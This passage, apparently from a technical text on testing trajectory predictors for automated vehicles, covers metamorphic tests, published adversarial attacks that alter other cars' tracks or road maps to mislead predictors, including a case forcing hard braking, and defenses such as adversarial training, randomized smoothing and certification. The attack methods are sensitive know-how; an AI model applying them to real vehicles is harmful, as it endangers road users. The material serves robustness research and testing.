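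Small samples make such counts unreliable. If 12 of 20 independently drawn paths cross the area before the change and 10 of 20 afterwards, the difference could easily be chance (z is about 0.6). With 600 of 1,000 before and 500 of 1,000 afterwards, z is about 4.5 and the predictor has clearly responded, but half the paths still lead through a solid barrier. The relation should therefore also require a minimum reduction. For YNet, the count isn't a good estimate of probability, because clustering spreads the 20 goals out. The probability map would be a better basis.

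The obstacle also has to lie on a predicted path. Otherwise it can't reduce the count, and the test would raise a false alarm. If the new object is a bench or a food stall, more pedestrians may walk up to it, so a decrease is the wrong result to expect.

### Relations on a recurrent predictor's memory

All these relations also apply to recurrent predictors. Trajectron++, a recurrent model that Mangalam and colleagues compared with YNet, produces random samples of paths, so a tester could run the Wasserstein procedure on it with little change. But shifting or mirroring a track doesn't specifically test the network's memory.

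There don't seem to be any published metamorphic tests of a recurrent path predictor's memory. The nearest equivalent is *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019), which tested software that uses an LSTM to predict computer outages from measurements such as memory use. The study used 19 relations, some of them for a separate part of the program that calculates correlations. The relations uncovered eight previously unknown problems in software that had already gone through ordinary validation. They also caught 29 of 44 bugs planted in a similar LSTM program written for the study.

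In one metamorphic relation, the tester adds a constant to all the training and validation data, and the forecast should rise by the same constant. In another, the tester adds a large constant only to the validation data. The new forecast should differ noticeably from the original, even after the tester subtracts the constant from it. If the two match exactly, the program has probably scaled the validation data by the validation data's minimum and maximum instead of the training data's. A path predictor could contain the same bug.

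These relations involve retraining, which is random. Ten training runs on identical data gave forecasts between 33.3 and 83.2 for the same input. From these, Dwarakanath and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 63.4 to 81.6 and treated a result outside it as a sign of a bug. But that interval is for the average of the runs, and two of the ten unaltered runs lie outside it. A tester who retrains only once should use the spread of individual runs, which gives a wider range of about 44 to 101.

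For a trained path predictor, a good first relation is exact. The forecast for one pedestrian must not depend on which unrelated track the program processed before. The tester runs track B alone, then runs track A followed by B, and compares the two forecasts for B. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has probably failed to clear the hidden state between tracks. (For a predictor that samples its paths, the random numbers must be the same in both runs.)

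#### A longer history

If a car has driven steadily along a straight road, the forecast should hardly depend on whether the predictor sees 5 or 20 seconds of that driving. The tester takes a long recording, keeps the final moment fixed and varies only how far back the track begins.

The GRU's mixing rule can be used to estimate how a longer history affects the hidden state. Suppose one entry of the state starts at 0, the candidate is always 1 and the update gate stays at 0.1. After n observations, the entry is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. At ten observations a second, it reaches 0.88 after 2 seconds and 0.995 after 5. Extending the history from 2 to 5 seconds therefore changes the entry noticeably, but extending it from 5 to 20 seconds barely changes it.

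An LSTM can behave differently because its memory can keep an old value and add to it. If it adds 0.02 at every step, the memory holds 1 after 5 seconds but 12 after a minute, a value that may never have occurred in training. A test with a long, uneventful track could reveal this fault, which a benchmark with 5-second histories would miss.

The relation does not hold if the added history contains new information. A car that stopped at three earlier houses may be delivering parcels, so a predictor could reasonably forecast a fourth stop. The tester should therefore begin with uneventful tracks.

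Shortening the history is easier because it needs no additional recording, and it imitates a road user who has just come into view. *Recover to Predict* (2026) notes that existing predictors get worse when the history is shorter than in training. *Adapting to Length Shift* (2024) studied the problem with AgentFormer, a transformer trained on 8 observations and tested on 2, 4 and 6, and compared the results with those of models trained separately for each length. The same comparison is useful in metamorphic tests. A short track contains less information, so some change in the forecast is unavoidable, but if a model trained on short tracks does much better, the missing information can't fully explain the original model's errors.

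#### A missing frame

Detectors sometimes briefly fail to detect a road user, so a tester can delete one of the 50 past observations and require the forecast to stay nearly the same. For a recurrent network, the result depends on how the program fills the gap.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, or 1 m per observation, and one observation is missing. If the program closes the gap, the network's input contains a jump of 2 m in one step, as if the car had briefly driven at 20 m/s. If the program enters zeros and measures positions from the car's current location, a car that was 20 m back appears to jump 20 m forward and back again. If it interpolates, the track stays the same. *UST* (2020) adds that a recurrent network can't determine at which time steps the remaining observations occurred, and that padding the track with dummy values adds noise.

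Some predictors are designed for incomplete trajectories, such as the one in *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory* (2022). *Joint Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction through Posterior Sampling* (2024) shows that other predictors differ widely in how well they handle missing frames. The experiment hid a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the past frames from two predictors, but never the current frame. With 75% hidden, GFTD's ADE and FDE, calculated jointly for all the pedestrians in a scene, rose by only 8.9% and 7.4% on average. A version of AgentFormer that received zeros in place of the hidden frames, and a mask to make it ignore them, no longer gave plausible paths when many frames were missing.

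That experiment compared forecasts with recordings, but a tester could compare the forecasts from the full and incomplete tracks with each other. Keeping the current frame also makes sense in a metamorphic test, because a pedestrian's first step off the kerb may appear only in that frame, and removing it ought to change the forecast.

#### A changed class on an unchanged track

In the Tempe crash, the system erased the woman's tracking history each time it reclassified her. To look for a similar fault in a recurrent predictor, the tester changes a person's class from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" at one time step and then changes it back. If the person has been crossing at 1.4 m/s, a constant-speed forecast puts them 4.2 m further on after 3 seconds. A tester might count anything below half that distance, 2.1 m, as a violation, in which case a forecast that the person will stand still clearly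 fails.

The timing of the change matters because a recurrent network may recover from it. Suppose a wrong class pushes an entry of the hidden state from 0.8 down to 0.26, and every later step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The entry is still 0.13 too low after half a second, but only 0.03 too low after a full second. A test that changes the class only early in the track would miss this temporary error. The tester should repeat the test with the change at successively later points in the track, ending with the latest observation, and record how long the forecast takes to recover.

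Changing the class for the whole track is a weaker test because some difference in the forecast is correct. Cyclists tend to keep to lanes and ride faster than people walk. The tester can still require the start of the predicted path to continue the observed movement.

Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, identify a design choice that makes such faults more likely. Predictors typically receive only the most likely class, even though many perception systems calculate a probability for each one. If "pedestrian" falls from 51% to 49% and "bicycle" rises from 49% to 51%, the input switches from pedestrian to bicycle although the evidence has hardly changed. Their predictor, HAICU, uses the probabilities instead, and its forecasts improved when the class was uncertain. It can also make counterfactual predictions,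 such as where the same track would lead if the road user were a cyclist. A tester could therefore move the probability gradually from one class to the other and look for a sudden jump in HAICU's forecast.

Changing an input other than position can make a forecast wrong. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021), LSTM-based predictors received a third number with each pair of coordinates. This number represented the noise in the observation and rose with the curvature of the track. In one example, the experimenters made it respond more strongly to curvature than it had in training but left the past positions unchanged. Two of the predictors then wrongly forecast that the pedestrian would abruptly slow down.

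## Adversarial tests of path predictors

An adversarial test can alter a road user's past track to represent sensor errors or another driver's actions. The positions can jump slightly if they represent sensor errors, but a track that represents a driver's actions must be one a real vehicle could follow, which rules out most small changes.

Suppose a predictor receives ten positions a second from a car driving straight ahead. Moving a single position 10 cm to the side implies that the car slid sideways at 1 m/s and then back at 1 m/s, which takes an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide. Drifting a full metre to the side over 4 seconds takes only about 0.25 m/s². If the only constraint were a maximum displacement between 10 cm and 1 m, it would therefore allow the impossible track and reject the one a car could easily drive.

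A single numerical limit on input changes works even worse when the inputs have different units. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks that forecast a test car's own path from 97 numbers, letting each number change by 0.05. That change is negligible for a speed in metres per second, but for lane curvature, in the usual unit of one over metres, it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The final displacement error (FDE) rose from under 8 cm to as much as 8 m, but part of that rise may come from inputs that describe a different road.

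### Objectives, limits and two kinds of search

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for tracks that an attacker could drive near an automated car. They tested three predictors with recurrent parts: FQA, which uses a single LSTM; GRIP++, which combines convolutional layers with a GRU; and Trajectron++, which contains both an LSTM and a GRU. Trajectron++ predicts several paths, and they used the most probable one. They took 100 scenes from each of three datasets of recorded traffic: Apolloscape and nuScenes, which cover city streets, and NGSIM, which covers highways.

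A large error isn't always useful to an attacker. An attacker who wants the automated car to brake for a lane change that never comes has to move the forecast towards that car's lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the search with six objectives: the average displacement error (ADE), the FDE, and the average deviation to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards. For example, if a car's recorded positions are (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), and the predictor outputs (10, 1), (20, 2) and (30, 3), the average deviation is 2 m to the left, −2 m to the right and 0 m forwards. If the predictor outputs (12, 0), (24, 0) and (36, 0) instead, the ADE is larger, at 4 m, but the deviation to the left is 0 m, so the error doesn't help an attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left.

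They limit the altered track in two ways. Its speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) must each stay within three standard deviations of their mean in the test data. Every position must also stay within 1 m of the original. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has (3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1 m to spare on each side.

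If a proposed change breaks a limit, the program multiplies the whole change by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that makes the track acceptable. Suppose the search proposes moving one position by 1.5 m and another by 0.6 m. A factor of 2/3 reduces these moves to 1 m and 0.4 m. If the car would still have to accelerate too hard, the program uses a smaller factor. A single position that breaks a limit therefore reduces the change to every position, whereas in a photograph the program can clip each pixel separately.

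The team used two searches. The first, projected gradient descent, needs the network's weights and ran for up to 100 rounds. The second, particle swarm optimisation, needs only the predictor's outputs. It moves ten candidate changes, called particles, through the space of possible changes, pulling each towards the best point it has reached and the best point any of them has reached.

The two searches did about equally well, although the gradient search needed smaller changes overall. A track has far fewer values to search than a photograph. Apolloscape supplies six past positions, or 12 coordinates, while a small colour image contains 120,000 numbers. Not being able to see a model's internals is therefore much less of a disadvantage for a team testing a supplier's path predictor than for one testing an image classifier.

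### How far the forecasts moved

Averaged over all combinations of predictor and data, the gradient-based search increased the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold because errors usually grow along a path, so an average deviation of 1.85 m to one side probably puts the last predicted position in another lane. The threshold is less meaningful for deviations along the road, because a car at 10 m/s covers 1.85 m in under a fifth of a second.

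They studied the limits more closely on Apolloscape, where the attacks had a larger effect than average.

| Search | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average deviation sideways | Average deviation along the road | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m bound, one forecast | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| 0.2 m bound, one forecast | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
| 1 m bound, every forecast for 3 seconds | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

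Reducing the bound to a fifth of its original value still left more than a third of the rise in ADE. Keeping the forecast wrong for 3 seconds was harder, because a single track then has to produce a wrong forecast at every moment. The last row is probably the most relevant to road safety, since a planner gets a new forecast several times a second and can often recover from a single bad one.

Removing half or all of the surrounding traffic made no clear difference to the attacks. The attacker can change the car's track but not the road, and giving Trajectron++ a map of the road lowered its ADE by 31% under attack and by 22% on ordinary tracks.

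Accuracy on ordinary tracks was a poor guide to accuracy under attack, as the ADEs of two of the predictors show.

| | FQA, ordinary | FQA, attacked | Trajectron++, ordinary | Trajectron++, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 1.31 m | 7.11 m |
| NGSIM | 5.44 m | 7.05 m | 2.31 m | 9.64 m |

Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA bases its forecasts mainly on the last two positions, so changes earlier in the track have little effect. Trajectron++ uses the whole track and quantities calculated from it, such as speed, so the search has more ways to change its forecasts. Like the steering network that passes every stability test by always driving straight ahead, FQA gains its advantage by ignoring information, which also makes it inaccurate on curves.

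Of the tracks designed for one predictor and tested on another, 90.25% increased the error above its ordinary level. The size of the effect depended mostly on the target predictor. Tracks designed for Trajectron++ caused errors on FQA that were 64.7% as large as on Trajectron++ itself, while in the opposite direction the figure was only 16.5%. A tester who tries a few tracks designed for a simpler public model could therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of a complex one.

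### A hard brake, and the cost of preventing it

In one scene, a car drives straight ahead in the lane beside the automated car, and GRIP++ forecasts that car's path with a sideways error of 0.18 m. The search looks for changes of up to 0.5 m to each past position that shift the forecasts to the left for 3 seconds. The average error rises to 1.27 m, and the predicted path now crosses the automated car's path. Under the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo, the automated car tries to stop before the crossing point, which requires braking at 12 m/s².

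That exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and probably what the tyres can deliver, and a car following close behind might well hit it. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator. The deviation of 1.27 m is below their threshold of 1.85 m, so a test using that threshold would have passed this forecast.

Acceleration changes unusually often in the adversarial tracks, so the team tried smoothing the tracks and training the predictors on randomly altered tracks. The table gives the average change in error on Apolloscape.

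| Measure | Error under attack | Error on ordinary tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training tracks, plus smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every track, in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious tracks, in use only | −12% | +6% |

In the braking scene, the measures taken during training reduced the deceleration needed from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking. The detector used for the last row caught 88% of adversarial tracks but also flagged 27% of ordinary ones. If one track in 10,000 were adversarial, it would flag about 2,700 ordinary tracks for every attack. As with adversarially trained image classifiers, even a small rise in error on ordinary tracks could reduce safety more than the protection improves it.

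### Changing the controls instead of the positions

Limits taken from recorded data can be much too loose. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) points out that accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10. Noise is one likely source of such values. The low sampling rate of two positions a second is a further problem, because a tester can calculate a car's average speed between positions but can't tell whether it braked and sped up again on the way.

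AdvDO first reconstructs a denser track that passes through the recorded positions and that a car could drive. It then changes the car's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its path instead of its positions, and calculates the new track step by step:

new speed = v + a × Δt,

new heading = θ + v × κ × Δt,

new position = old position + v × Δt in the direction of the heading.

For example, suppose a car is driving straight at 10 m/s and the search adds a curvature of 0.01 per metre for one second. The car ends up about half a metre to the side and has turned about 6 degrees. The sideways acceleration is v²κ, or 1 m/s², which is a gentle turn. The positions can't jump because each one follows from the previous one. The search also penalises tracks that come too close to other vehicles or stray too far from the original.

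Cao and colleagues compared their method with Zhang and colleagues' search on 150 nuScenes scenes. They also ran a corrected version of that search with limits from real vehicles. The ADEs below are for predictors that received a map.

| Search | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m |
| Original search | 2.34 m | 2.53 m |
| Original search with real vehicle limits | 1.88 m | 1.93 m |
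| AdvDO, current motion fixed | 2.23 m | 2.48 m |
| AdvDO, starting motion fixed | 3.39 m | 3.20 m |

Between 10% and 12% of the original search's tracks needed impossible steering. When restricted to real vehicle limits, that search barely increased the prediction error, but AdvDO found tracks within such limits that increased it much more. As with image classifiers, a weak search can make a predictor look more robust than it is.

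Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 AdvDO tracks and judged that, on average, only 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. To see the effect on driving, Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to two planners. When the automated car followed a single 6-second plan, it collided in 26 of 150 scenes using one planner and 10 using the other. Replanning every half second reduced the counts to 12 and 7. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve to avoid a crash as a human driver might.

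### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Both searches by Zhang and colleagues use the size of the error to guide each step. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only a yes-or-no answer at each step, such as whether the forecast has moved more than 2 m to the left.

The search begins with a heavily altered track for which the answer is yes. It then alternates between changes that keep the track about equally far from the original and changes that bring it closer. The program keeps a change only if the answer is still yes. In one example, the mean squared difference from the original fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007.

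Li and colleagues put no physical limits on this search because they expect a track close to the original to remain drivable. They check the tracks afterwards with a vehicle model and count only drivable ones as successes. Between 76% and 81% of attacks on GRIP++ and on Trajectron++ without a map made the car appear to turn, speed up or slow down. With a map, the rate for Trajectron++ fell to 41%. In a separate test aimed at overall accuracy, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its ordinary value.

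The method suits components whose internals testers can't inspect and predictors whose gradients are useless. It still needs some access to the predictor's output, because somebody has to compare the predicted path with the recorded one to produce each yes-or-no answer. An attacker on the road would see only how the automated car reacts, not the predicted path.

### When the recorded future no longer fits

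All these searches measure error against the path the car took in the original recording. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this comparison is flawed because, once the tester has altered the car's past path, the car may no longer be able to follow its recorded future path.

In their example, a car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated car. The search changes the turning car's past motion so that it can no longer make the turn, and the predictor forecasts that it won't. This forecast is right for the altered car, but its measured error is large because the test compares it with the recorded left turn.

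The flaw can produce large errors from changes that look harmless. Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s, and the search makes it accelerate at 2 m/s² during the last second of its past. It is now 1 m ahead of its recorded position and travelling at 12 m/s. A predictor that forecasts a steady 12 m/s from there puts the car at 13, 25 and 37 m over the next three seconds, while the recording has it at 10, 20 and 30 m. Measured against the recording, this sensible forecast has an ADE of 5 m and an FDE of 7 m. To return to the recorded positions, the car would have to brake hard and then speed up.

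This may explain part of AdvDO's success. AdvDO caused much larger prediction errors when it fixed the car's motion at the start of the track than when it fixed the motion at the moment of the forecast. Fixing the motion at the start lets the car reach the moment of the forecast with a different speed and heading, so the recorded future is less likely to fit the altered track.

#### Altering the past and the future together

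To fix this, Schumann and colleagues search for one continuous track that covers both the past and the future. Like AdvDO, they change acceleration and curvature, here by at most 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre respectively at each step. Every past position must stay within 0.9 m of the original. In the future part of the track, the car may run ahead of or behind its recorded timing but must stay within 0.9 m of the recorded path, so it still makes the same left turn. A penalty that grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.9 m enforces both rules.

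Trajectron++ was tested on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of each track and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives the results of the search for the largest average displacement error (ADE).

| What the search changed | ADE | Average acceleration in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, limited only by distance | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
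| Past positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, future not limited | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, future near the recorded path | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the apparent vulnerability disappeared. An average acceleration of 49 m/s² is about five times that of gravity, and some tracks implied turns with a radius of 5 cm. Zhang and colleagues' limits worked so poorly here partly because the simulator data include collisions, whose extreme accelerations loosened the limits. The error in the last row is still twice its ordinary value, so the predictor has a real weakness.

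The last row probably understates the worst-case ADE. When the team searched for the largest FDE under the same rules, they found tracks with an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice what the search for the largest ADE had found, so that search must have stopped well short of the worst case. The comparison also remains partly flawed, because the program still measures errors against the original recorded future, not the altered one. If the altered car ends up half a metre further along the same path, even an exact forecast is counted as half a metre off.

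The same kind of attack had a larger effect in a later experiment on recordings from German roundabouts, where changes of at most 25 cm raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 0.116 m to 4.989 m.

### Leaving the road and colliding

A tester who counts predicted paths that leave the road as failures needs only the map, not the car's recorded future path. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses this check in a search that bends the road instead of altering how a car drives.

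From 5 m ahead of the car, their program shifts each point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on its distance. It can create a single bend, two opposite bends or a series of waves. For waves, the shift at distance d beyond the starting point is

A × (1 − cos(2π × B × d)).

With A = 6 m and B = 0.017 per metre, values from one of their examples, the road swings 12 m to one side and back every 59 m. The tightest part of this road has a radius R of about 15 m. To keep the scene drivable, the program slows the car's past track if its speed exceeds

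√(μ × g × R),

where μ is the friction between tyres and road (0.7) and g is gravity. Here the limit is about 10 m/s. The search then tries different bends and keeps the one that puts the most predicted positions off the road.

| Predictor | Scenes with a position off the road, original maps | The same, altered maps | Share of all predicted positions off the road, altered maps |
|---|---|---|---|
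| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows a control, a simple program that follows the middle of the lane and is constrained by a model of a car's steering. It stayed on the road in almost every scene, so the altered roads were drivable. The three neural networks had probably seen few such bends, because their training data came only from parts of Pittsburgh and Miami.

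Bahari and colleagues also searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads similar to the altered ones, and found real places where LaneGCN's forecast leaves the road, including a street in New York. These examples show that the altered roads are realistic, but because the examples were selected, they don't show how often LaneGCN would fail in those places. Training LaneGCN further on altered scenes reduced the share of predicted positions off the road by 40% and the number of failed scenes by 30%, with no loss of accuracy on the original maps.

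An attack can also use collisions as its criterion, trying to make a predictor forecast a collision that won't happen. Schumann and colleagues list earlier work by Saadatnejad and colleagues among such attacks. The search minimises the smallest distance between the other car's predicted path and the automated car's recorded one. In the left-turn experiment, it raised the share of predicted paths with a collision only from 1.5% to about 2%.

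Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for tracks that lead to a real collision while the forecast looks as harmless as before. When the search changed acceleration and curvature, about 72% of the resulting tracks hit the automated car. This is the more dangerous error, because the car would have at most 1.2 seconds to react. But it's less clear that the predictor is at fault. The largest shift in past positions averaged only 5 to 7 cm, so the attacker was essentially driving normally and then steering into the other car, which no predictor can know from the past. It would be fairer to require that at least some of the predictor's 100 predicted paths include the collision.

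### Training on adversarial tracks

In adversarial training, the predictor learns from altered tracks. At each step, a short search finds a change to the track that makes the forecast worse, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the forecast back toward the recorded path.

Predictors that choose their paths at random complicate the search, because the random choices obscure the gradient. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random numbers with their average during the search. Its method, RobustTraj, also trains on the unaltered tracks and on artificial tracks that a car could drive, and penalises large changes in the network's internal summary of the past. The table shows AgentFormer's ADE for the best of five paths, with attacks that move each past coordinate by up to 0.5 m.

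| Training | Ordinary tracks | Attacked tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m |
| Zhang and colleagues' altered tracks and smoothing | 2.17 m | 4.14 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m |

RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46% and increased the error without an attack by less than 3%. With a planner attached and the attack bounded at 1 m, it also eliminated the ten collisions that the attack had caused with the ordinary predictor.

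These numbers are impressive, but the attack limited only how far each position could move. nuScenes gives two positions a second, so moving successive positions 1 m to the left, right and left again adds a sideways acceleration of 16 m/s². Some of the protection may therefore be against tracks that no car can drive. The training also treats the recorded future as correct for every altered past. In the example of the car that has sped up to 12 m/s, the training would teach the predictor to forecast the old 10 m/s. A predictor that learns to ignore small changes of speed may react late when a real driver accelerates.

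Training against AdvDO's drivable tracks had a larger downside. It reduced AgentFormer's ADE under that attack from 3.39 m to 2.54 m, but raised the share of forecasts leaving the road on ordinary tracks from 4.7% to 8.1%. The share rose to 10.2% when Cao, Xiao and colleagues trained with Zhang and colleagues' original search instead, so the more realistic training tracks did less damage.

### Averaging over noisy copies

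Randomised smoothing can protect a predictor without retraining it. It adds different random noise to several copies of the past track, runs the predictor on each copy and averages the forecasts. This tends to remove the effect of a carefully designed change to the track.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies of the input. They added the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, and attacked the predictors with the method that alters past and future together. The noise in these examples had a standard deviation of 0.25 m for positions, or the equivalent for acceleration and steering.

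| Predictor and scenes | Smoothing | ADE, ordinary | ADE, attack up to 0.25 m | ADE, attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 6.335 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | positions | 0.341 m | 1.405 m | 2.708 m |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | controls, also in training | 0.376 m | 0.487 m | 1.104 m |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.169 m | 1.867 m | 2.952 m |
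| ADAPT, left turns | controls | 1.164 m | 1.509 m | 1.428 m |

Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on ordinary left turns for ADAPT, a transformer-era predictor without Trajectron++'s recurrent design. At roundabouts, it roughly tripled Trajectron++'s ordinary error, though the error stayed below 40 cm. That result doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that smoothing reduces ordinary accuracy at most marginally. The best kind of noise also differed between the predictors, so a team would have to test several settings on its own model.

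At junctions, averaging can also produce a path that no car would take. In the earlier example, 70% of paths end at (30, 0) and 30% at (15, 15), so the average ends at (25.5, 4.5). A tester should therefore run off-road checks on the averaged paths as well. The search should also attack the complete smoothed predictor, not just the original one.

### What a certified radius guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can cause a specified failure. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates such guarantees for pedestrian predictors, using the same idea of adding noise.

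The tester first chooses a safety threshold, such as an ADE of 2 m from the recorded path. The program then makes 10,000 noisy copies of the past tracks, runs the predictor 20 times on each and counts the copies for which at least one of the 20 paths meets the threshold. From this count, it calculates a cautious lower estimate p of the true share, with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

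R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.4 m and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.4 × 2.33, or about 0.93 m.

Even if all 10,000 copies pass, p reaches only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. More noise gives a larger possible radius but can make the forecasts worse. The best-of-20 ADE of the predictor MemoNet rose from 0.21 m without smoothing to 0.59 m with σ = 1 m, while that of Trajectron++ stayed just below its original 0.29 m.

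A stricter version of the certificate covers all the predicted paths instead of the best of 20. For one pedestrian outside a hotel, smoothed Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m at a threshold of 2 m, which is about the largest radius that the 1,000 noisy copies in this experiment could certify. AgentFormer and MemoNet had no certificate at 2 m, but had radii of 0.25 m and 0.17 m at a threshold of 3 m.

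The guarantee is narrower than a radius of 0.73 m suggests:

- It applies to the whole track together. The radius is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, so if all eight past positions move equally, each may move by only 0.26 m. Shifts in other pedestrians' tracks count towards the same total. With four people and equal shifts, 13 cm is left for each position.
- It applies to the smoothed predictor. A car that runs the original network without the noisy copies has no guarantee. *TrajRS* describes another method, TrajPAC, that examines the original network through a simpler substitute, but at best this gives a lower limit on the safe radius.
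- Strictly, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies would still pass after the change. The program checks the single representative path that it outputs only for the unaltered track.
- It needs the recorded future. The program can certify a recorded pedestrian afterwards, but not one whom the car is approaching. It also assumes that the recorded path remains the right answer for every track within the radius, so it inherits the flaw that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues found in adversarial tests.

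The choice of threshold matters as much as the radius. The forecasts in this experiment cover 4.8 seconds in 12 steps. If a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 m/s and the predictor forecasts that they will stand still, the ADE is about 3.6 m. That forecast fails a threshold of 2 m but passes one of 4 m, which is among the thresholds for which *TrajRS* reports radii. A predictor could therefore receive a certificate even if it made the same mistake as the one in Tempe.

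## How far the tests can be trusted

A tester can measure a test's errors with two rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the test flags, and the missed-fault rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes.

Suppose a component is wrong on 200 of 10,000 follow-up inputs, and a metamorphic test catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other inputs.

| | Component wrong | Component right | Total |
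|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Test passes | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about a quarter of the 650 alarms are real. The test gives the right verdict on 94.7% of the inputs, but a test that passed everything would be right on 98%. If the developers improve the component until it fails on only 20 inputs, the same test raises 515 alarms, of which 16 are real. So a test that works well early in a project can later produce mostly false alarms, even though the test hasn't changed.

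If the team knows both rates, it can estimate the number of failures without reviewing anything:

failures = (alarms − false-alarm rate × inputs) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The estimate here is (650 − 500) / 0.75 = 200, but it is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the team assumes a rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 68.

A reviewer can find the false alarms by checking the 650 flagged inputs. Missed faults are harder to find because they are among the 9,350 inputs that passed. A random sample of 300 passes would contain 1.3 missed faults on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none.

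### Comparing verdicts with people's judgement

Testers rarely measure both rates. One exception is *AutoMT* (2025), which describes a tool that uses language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into metamorphic relations. The tool edits road images to fit each relation and checks whether driving networks change their speed or steering as the relation requires. Fifteen licensed drivers judged 118 of these cases, and the table compares their judgements with the test results.

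| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation held | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The paper's false positive rate of 14.8% and false negative rate of 19% are shares of all cases. By the definitions above, the false-alarm rate is 14.8 / (14.8 + 36.9), or 29%, and the missed-fault rate is 19 / (19 + 29.3), or 39%. The results from the relations matched the drivers' judgments on 66.2% of the cases. Flagging cases at random, at the same rates, would have produced matches on about half.

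Some disagreements between the tests and the drivers came from the relations. When the tool added a red light, one network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another case, a network kept its speed in added snow, which violated the relation, but the drivers thought that was fine. The drivers also disagreed among themselves (Fleiss' kappa of 0.25), so their judgement is a rough standard for judging the tests.

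### Planting faults

A tester can do without judges by planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch, which software engineers call mutation testing. In a small example, Dwarakanath and colleagues seeded bugs in a convolutional network, and their image relations caught half of them.

Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, tested 11 metamorphic relations on faulty versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the most common class among the training examples most similar to it. They used two tools to make small changes to the classifier's code, and tested the relations on 709 of the resulting faulty versions. One relation, for example, reorders the class labels in the training data and requires the predictions to change accordingly. Another adds a feature equally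 associated with every class and requires the predictions to stay the same.

The relations caught 105 of the 709 faults, or 14.8%. An earlier study had reported that the same relations caught 19 of 24 faults. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier faults came from a selected set of code changes that didn't represent the possible faults well.

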